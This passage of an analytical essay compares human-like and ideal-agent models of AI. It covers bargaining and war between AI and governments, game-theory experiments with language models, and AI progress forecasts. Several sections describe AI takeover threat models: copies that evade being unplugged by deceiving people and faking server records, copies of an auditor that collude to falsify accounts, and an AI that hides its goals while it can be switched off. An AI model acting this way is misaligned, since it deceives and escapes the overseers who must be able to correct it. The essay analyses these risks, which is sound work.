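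His best point is that a legal copy reset to its saved state every evening forgets the case it is working on. The group can save the copy again after it has learned the case, as Shulman proposes, but then it has to test the new version's loyalty too. The group may also be unable to merge the legal copy with the sales copy.

In the ideal-agent model, copies don't need loyalty to cooperate if they all have the same goal for the world. If two copies both want the company to have as much cash as possible, neither minds which of them gets the bigger budget or which one the company deletes. They may have different information, but they have every reason to share it. But if each copy wants a high score for itself, they are rivals.

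Rival copies might still cooperate because they make decisions in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A common version pays you these points:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so on the usual reasoning both players defect and get 1 point each. But a copy of you in the same position will probably choose whatever you choose. If the chance of that is q, you can expect

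3q points for cooperating, and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q points for defecting.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. An ideal agent that accepted this reasoning would cooperate with its copies even if they couldn't communicate.

If a company has one copy of an AI check another's accounts, the two copies could cheat the owners together. Human-like copies would first have to trust each other, and one of them might tell the owners. Ideal agents would not face these obstacles if they shared a goal that false accounts would serve.

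### Why an ideal agent would usually rather make a deal

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so it is odd that rational leaders ever fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, sets out the puzzle with two sides dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

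to each side, and both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

Both sides can prefer a deal to war even if one is much stronger. Suppose an AI and a government are in a dispute over $100. The AI would win a war for it with probability *p*, and the war would cost the AI *a* dollars and the government *b* dollars. The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 100*p* − *a*, and the government prefers any deal that gives the AI less than 100*p* + *b*. These limits are *a* + *b* dollars apart, so the costs of war make a deal possible. Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over.

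People can expect a decent deal from an ideal agent only while they could do it serious damage. If the AI is 99% sure to win a war that would cost it only $1, it won't accept less than $98 of the $100 at stake. The government then gets $2 at most, so peace is nearly as bad for it as defeat.

Private information can prevent a deal. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. Two perfectly rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, so these two must have different information. They could tell each other what they know, but each has an incentive to bluff. Suppose the AI has found a flaw in the government's missile software. If it describes the flaw, the government will fix it. If it only claims to have found one, the government has no reason to believe it, because an AI that had found nothing would claim the same,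 so the AI may have to attack to prove its strength.

Deals also fail when one side can't commit to keeping them. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the $100, attacking first is worth $60, and no split gives both sides $60. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes war by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason quite like this. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

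A change in the balance of power is more dangerous. Suppose the government and the AI have $100 to divide every year for ten years. The government would win a war now with a probability of 70%, but from next year its chance falls to 10%. The winner takes everything from then on, and war still costs each side $20. If the government fights now, it can expect

0.7 × $1,000 − $20 = $680.

If it waits, the AI can let it have all of this year's $100. From next year, though, the AI needs to leave it only as much as it could get by fighting, so the government can expect

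$100 + (0.1 × $900 − $20) = $170.

A permanent 70–30 split would give the government $700 and the AI $300. Both would prefer that to a war now, which is worth $680 to the government and $280 to the AI. But nothing stops the AI from demanding more next year, so the government attacks, even though both sides are rational, agree about the odds and know what the other wants. A government that trusted the AI, or put off the decision to attack, would avoid war but end up with very little.

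Powell (2006) also found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down, and AI could cause unusually large shifts. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between people and AI, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and its abilities might jump suddenly. The same logic applies between countries, and the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that a state might attack a rival that is close to building superintelligence.

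Software might also make promises easier to check. Shulman imagines two countries, each run by copies from its own superorganism, that enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, and both sides regularly reset them to a saved state, so they can report a violation but can't take secrets home. This might solve the government's problem if the government could confirm that the inspectors' software did what the AI said it did. People can't yet do that if Goldstein is right about how hard AI is to interpret.

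### Pride, fear and loyalty

The fast-human model adds emotions to these calculations, and some make agreement more likely while others make it less likely. Suppose both sides in Fearon's example consider any share below $55 an insult and would rather fight than accept it. No split satisfies them both, even though war is worth only $30 to each. Fearon mentions that emotion can also interfere when leaders believe nationalist talk about their soldiers' superior courage and overestimate their chances of winning.

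Pride and loyalty can also make it harder to divide what is in dispute. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land fairly freely, and Fearon thinks later leaders couldn't partly because of the rise of nationalism. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that preceded the Franco-Prussian war, an ideal agent might have proposed that the two candidates take turns as king, but presumably nobody did.

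Fear usually makes a peaceful settlement easier to reach. If dread makes a war that costs each side $20 feel as though it costs $45, each side values fighting at only $5, and both would accept any split that gives each at least $6. But fear of a surprise attack gives a side a reason to attack first.

Shulman's superorganisms would have much less of this fear. He imagines a country that can destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its own population when the rival retaliates. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its members on captured hardware, so the loss would be no worse than its usual deletions. The superorganism would therefore lose very little by fighting, which in Fearon's model leaves less room for a deal. A superorganism could be made up of minds copied from humans, so minds that fit the fast-human model wouldn't necessarily be as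 cautious as humans.

Loyalty to a promise would help most. A leader who keeps promises even when they would gain by breaking them could agree to the 70–30 split and stick to it. An ideal agent that cares only about the money can't credibly offer this, so it loses $20. If it could prove the change to the government, it would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it couldn't break the deal. Fearon notes a simpler option, in which the rising side gives up some of the sources of its new strength. For an AI, that might mean handing over chips.

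### Taking power by weight of numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A rough calculation from today's language models gives a figure closer to 10 million, but the copies could also earn money and rent more chips.

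Karnofsky then considers how the copies might avoid being unplugged. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, or fake the records of a company's servers so the servers seemed to be working normally. Once they had somewhere safe, they could build up weapons and recruit more allies. They wouldn't need to cause much trouble beforehand, just as people planning a revolution mostly wait until they have a real chance.

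So the danger doesn't depend on superhuman thought. But Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, and leaves the reasons for another time. An ideal agent would have a reason, because power helps with most goals (instrumental convergence). People also seize power sometimes, though most who could join a coup don't.

Human plots often fail because someone talks. If each of 1,000 plotters independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that it stays secret is

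0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%.

With 10,000 plotters, the chance that nobody reports the plot falls to about 1 in 22,000. A plot among several hundred million human-like minds therefore seems hopeless if they decide independently, but copies of one mind don't decide independently. If one copy in a given situation would keep quiet, the others in that situation probably would too, so nearly all of them might report the plot or nearly none. Developers could make a report more likely by training copies differently and rewarding any that come forward.

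Economists have long studied a milder version of this problem, in which an employer (the principal) hires an agent it can't fully watch. Hanson argued in 2019 that this research gives little support to the fear that cleverer agents bring disaster. The agent usually gains an agency rent, meaning pay above what it could earn elsewhere, and the employer still benefits from hiring it.

Suppose a shop manager could steal $10,000 a year, with a 50% chance of being caught and sacked. The owner can keep the manager honest by paying $20,000 more than any other job would, because the manager then risks losing

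0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000.

If an AI manager is clever enough to cut the chance of being caught to 10%, the extra pay has to rise to $100,000, and if the chance falls to zero, no amount is enough.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research in 2020 and thought it settled less than Hanson believed. They didn't find that it supported the fear of disaster, but few of its models include an agent far more capable than its employer, and most assume that the law will enforce the contract. Hanson's reading seems right for AI that people can still catch and replace, but it is little help in predicting what an AI that could take over the courts would do.

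### How language models play

Researchers have had language models play many of these games for points. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from around 2023 in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 scored best overall but was unforgiving. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never again cooperated with a partner that had defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

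GPT-4 did worse in a game about a couple choosing between football and ballet. Each prefers a different event, but neither gets any points if they go separately. People often solve this by taking turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two met only half the time. Game theory recommends that selfish players defect in all ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, but in this game even a selfish player would have scored more by alternating with its partner.

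*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which no player knew when a match would end. After each phase, players with high scores multiplied and those with low scores died out. The best strategy depends on how long the match is likely to last. For example, your partner might cooperate until you defect and then defect for good. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns an average of 10 × 3 = 30 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. If the chance is 75%, the match lasts 1⅓ rounds on average, so cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5⅓.

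Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received identical prompts. Gemini cooperated less when matches were shorter, as theory recommends. It cooperated 85% of the time in long matches and 2.2% in short ones. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time in long matches and 96% in short ones, and it was eliminated in the tournament with short matches.

Newer models differ just as much. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, with over 800,000 decisions in all. In games of pure competition or coordination, the models were fairly alike and close to the theoretical benchmarks. Their cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma varied enormously:

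| | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% |
| People | About 37% in one-round games | 10–20% |
| Game theory, for selfish players | 0% | 0% |

In theory, players defect in every round. Nobody can punish you after the last round, so you defect in it. Both players know this, so cooperating in the second-to-last round earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. GPT-5 Nano played almost exactly like this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated and then always defected at the end. This can be a better strategy than constant defection, because a partner who might return cooperation is worth keeping until the last round. Claude was more cooperative than people.

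Claude's play could be rational. If it values its partner's points as much as its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5, so an ideal agent with those values would cooperate even in the last round. Affonso also allows that Claude may not have applied the backwards reasoning. Either way, a forecaster who knew only that the players were capable could not have predicted these results. A model's developer mattered more than its size, generation or reasoning ability, which fits the view that training gives each AI its own character.

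Successive models did not move towards one benchmark either. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that researchers could calibrate models to reproduce overall human patterns without instructing them to play particular characters.

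### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested bargaining under threat. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

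Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, not even a minimal concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

The models resembled neither Fearon's rational leaders, who would give up a little to avoid losing a lot, nor human leaders, who have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. The set-up could also explain some of the difference. A model that treats the simulation as a game to win loses nothing when imaginary cities are destroyed, so it doesn't face the losses that would make a deal better than war. In some scenarios, the instructions to a leader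 also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this when it escalated.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly by holding back while its rival advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight and was far more willing to use nuclear weapons. An ideal agent might well gamble at the last moment if it were about to lose everything anyway, but the passive losses in the other games are harder to explain as ideal play. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded restraint and that the deadline overrode it, though the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

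Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time while the stakes were low. Once it moved to nuclear options, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. A cunning human leader and an ideal agent could both have played this way, so this behaviour doesn't favour either model.

Payne also had each model play against a copy of itself. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats, while two copies of Claude fought to a decisive finish in seven turns. Copies that share a goal may be natural allies, but these copies were defending rival countries.

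## How the models have fared in forecasting AI progress

Anyone preparing for AI that can bargain with governments needs some idea of when it will arrive. Nearly all published estimates of the date come from people who measure AI against human workers. The ideal-agent model gives very few dates, but it suggests that progress may have sudden effects and won't stop at the human level.

### Measuring AI in human time

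Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One of her starting points was the brain. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, then by the age of 32, which is about a billion seconds, a person has used

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Developers passed that figure in 2022 without producing anything like an adult worker. Cotra had given it little weight, since machines learn less efficiently than children. She gave more weight to calculations in which training on longer tasks takes more computing. An AI that works for an hour before finding out whether it did well needs about 3,600 times as much computing for each piece of feedback as one that finds out after a second.

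Cotra's median date for advanced AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The estimate depended heavily on how quickly better methods would reduce the computing needed for training. Cotra assumed they would halve it every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computing needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had suspected forecasters of choosing early dates because they hoped to live to see advanced AI, but came to think they were biased towards later dates.

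In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo proposed a scale based on human working time. A "one-hour AGI" beats most experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts get an hour for each task. The scale can also include the number of people, so superintelligence might mean outperforming all eight billion humans working together for a year.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, measures something similar. People do a set of mostly software tasks, METR records how long they take, and AI models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

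chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is how long the task takes a person and k is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures make k about 0.8, so GPT-5 should have completed a task that takes a person eight hours about a quarter of the time.

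Progress since then has been fast. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by March. An MIT talk, CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, had extrapolated the older trend to predict a 50% horizon of a full day's work in early 2027, so AI probably got there about a year early. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April.

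The estimate of about 12 hours is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in these estimates as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, turning 12 hours into 5 or 28. The doubling time hardly changed, so METR's chart is a better guide to the speed of progress than to what AI can do today.

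*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time. An AI that improved at a constant rate would have seemed to speed up as it crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, and then to slow down.

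The horizons also seem to be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's tasks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from METR's tasks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A ten-hour estimate, for example, would correspond to about 18 minutes in OpenAI's own work. Naam also found that the gap was growing. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's estimates to predict when AI will replace researchers.

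### Counting researchers

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, treats AI as a workforce of sped-up human programmers. Its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This equals the labour of 1.5 million programmers, but research speeds up only about fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Later, the scenario moves closer to the ideal-agent model, as a more advanced AI hides its goals and designs its successor to serve them.

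So far the scenario has been too fast in some ways and too slow in others. Its curve for the 80% time horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025, while real AI reached three hours the following April. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. At 80%, an event the scenario places in October 2027 would happen in about May 2028. But the hardest predictions, about AI taking over AI research and then becoming superintelligent, can't be checked yet.

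METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty in the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and considers this pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

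In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra works out how much extra labour this would take. Suppose that better methods used to supply half of each year's progress and extra chips the other half. If total progress doubles while the contribution from chips stays the same, better methods have to supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. If labour and computing matter equally for finding those methods, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers need to get through

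3² = 9 times as much work.

Cotra ends up with an estimated speedup of about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times. Cotra compares the speedup to putting each researcher in a "time warp bubble", where they live through ten days for every day outside, and warns against imagining that each researcher now has a team of ten.

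This is a very pure form of the fast-human model, and the answer depends on how easily cognitive labour can replace chips. Cotra's calculation in effect assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ were 0.7, the same threefold improvement would take 26 times as much labour, and if it were 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. So if METR is right about the cause, the lowest values of σ look too pessimistic, at least for modest speed-ups. Cheaper or larger experiments could still explain part of the acceleration.

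### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd went back over 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most had been too slow.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath**, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| **LiveCodeBench Pro**, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
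| **80% time horizon** | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| **Share of work tasks done with AI's help** | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| **Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind** | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

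Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the worst at forecasting AI progress. AI researchers did better on the whole, though not on mathematics. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, you would have done well by assuming that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

Neither model explains most of these errors. Todd says he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. It grows 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and 6.5-fold at the second. Todd also misread low scores. On the kind of curve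 that AI progress tends to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Extending the recent trend, which requires no view about minds, would have produced better forecasts than most of the experts made.

The table makes forecasters look worse than they were, because its six failures aren't independent. Test scores and revenue all rose with the same surge in AI. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this combination of fast progress on tests and slow change in the wider economy when they called AI a normal technology.

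### Sudden results

The ideal-agent model can't supply many dates, because it describes the best action but not when someone will build a machine that finds it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve looks smooth, but they don't find this comforting. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then only a few more hours to cover the dish. Yudkowsky and Soares think a threshold effect is probable, as they believe happened with our ancestors, but their case for the danger doesn't require one.

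Scores on ARC-AGI-3 appear to have risen very suddenly. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, ARC Prize verified the first score of 100%, by GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

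A score can jump like this while the skill behind it improves steadily. Imagine a game that you win only by making 100 correct moves in a row:

| Chance of getting each move right | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The AI's moves get steadily more reliable, although its wins alone make it look hopeless in March and excellent by November. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows that the set-up matters a lot. Since people can solve everything on the test, even a perfect score isn't evidence of superhuman ability.

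AI has progressed from novice to expert much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases and one of seven Millennium Prize problems. In about two years, AI went from struggling with high-school problems to solving one that no professional mathematician had solved, while chess computers took more than four decades to get from novice to world champion.

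This counts against the expectation that AI would take a long time to cross the range of human ability, and it fits Yudkowsky's picture of people bunched together on a much longer scale. But developers also spent far more on computing in those two years than anyone ever spent on chess. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves can't settle it.

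### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as you count higher, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how much that estimate can differ from the true count. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and found every step valid. He didn't publish an ordinary paper. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change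 Everything*).

In 2021, Yudkowsky allowed that this might happen before AI became a threat to the world. He deserves some credit for that, since AI researchers in 2024 did not expect anything of the kind until about 2054. But people who expect advanced AI to be like millions of fast mathematicians could have allowed for it too.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not yet show that AI can have thoughts no human could have had. A computer has confirmed it and nobody can yet explain it, which is close to what people would need to show that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. But mathematicians have had only two weeks to study it, and much of the difficulty may be its length. Reading its 250,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take 34 years, even if every page were easy. A person also helped to find the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*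 (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Mathematicians' efforts to understand the proof should help show what sort of achievement it was. If they can shorten it to a few hundred pages of familiar ideas, it will look like human work done extremely fast. If specialists still can't explain why it works after years of trying with AI help, that would be good evidence of a qualitatively new kind of thought.

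Researchers could also give an older model 100 or 1,000 times as much computing power and set it the same problem. If it succeeded, the newer model would differ from it only in degree. If it kept failing in the same place however long it ran, the newer model could probably do something that the older one couldn't. One success wouldn't establish a trend, so they would need to repeat the test with dozens of problems.

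### One number for uneven ability

METR's method requires knowing how long a task takes a person, and nobody had ever proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years, so anyone who insisted on a figure would have to put Claude's horizon for this kind of work at more than a century. Yet the same generation of models fails at tasks a competent researcher does in an ordinary week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new ways of evaluating AI in METR's latest tests, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

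Averages can hide large differences between an AI's abilities. Suppose an AI succeeds at every programming task that would take a person up to 1,000 hours, but succeeds at tasks requiring judgement only if they would take a person ten minutes or less. If 60% of the tasks in a test are programming and the rest require judgement, the AI succeeds more than half the time at every length up to 1,000 hours, so its 50% horizon is 1,000 hours. If only 40% are programming, its success rate falls below half once tasks take longer than ten minutes, so its horizon is ten minutes. This modest change to the test changes the same AI's score by a factor of 6,000.

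Counting AIs as researchers has the same problem. This AI could do the work of thousands of excellent staff for a firm that needs programs written, but it would be useless to one that needs someone to choose which programs to write. Real models are less extreme. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167 for software, but its overall score is two points lower than Astra's. So even with real models, which one is more capable depends on the task.

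The ideal-agent model handles this unevenness no better. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't design a useful test isn't approaching the best possible action in every domain. Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency at least applies to one domain at a time, so a forecaster could call an AI efficient relative to people in formal proof but not in research planning. That would be more accurate than a single headcount, but much harder to plot as a trend.

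### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In November 2026 he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or discovering new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works, even if nobody understands it. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas could be extremely valuable to such a company.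 He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One AI researcher he knows argues that people had the ingredients to invent it two years earlier.

That argument is plausible, but it rests on AI being able to tell which combinations are promising. Judging this is harder than checking a proof, because a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. When Epoch AI asked models to invent such a method, the models did badly and exaggerated their results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He expects AI that does AI research to supply those abilities, so his argument depends on AI doing that research before it has them.

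Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He has probably brought his dates forward, since an earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

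His main disagreement is about whether AI can improve itself very quickly without more chips or new data from the outside world. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

A small difference in that feedback loop can produce most of the gap in their dates. Suppose AI becomes twice as good at research over the next six months, and that reaching superintelligence takes ten such doublings. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, all ten take 19 months, ending in mid-2028. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, they take 13 years, ending in late 2039. Two people could therefore agree on what AI can do today and what it will do by next summer, but still forecast dates more than a decade apart.

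They are also forecasting slightly different things. AI could match the best experts in every field years before it does all the work in factories, hospitals and building sites. In the earlier interview, Besiroglu compared intelligence to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution, which mattered but was only one of many changes, alongside those in farming, transport, law and finance. Someone who shares that view will give a later date for automating the economy than for building a very clever AI.

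The choice between fast humans and ideal agents explains little of the gap between forecasts. Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo all describe AI as labour that speeds up research, but they differ over how much that labour can achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Forecasting an early date also doesn't require believing in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, who long argued for a fast but smooth takeoff, now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

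The choice of model matters more for what people expect afterwards. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how AI that vastly outnumbers and outthinks us would treat us, and about how reassuring it is that today's AI mostly seems nice. If AI keeps the human-like character it learned in training, its present behaviour is decent evidence of how it will behave later. That behaviour is much weaker evidence to someone who expects an ideal agent, because an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to be nice while people could still switch it off.
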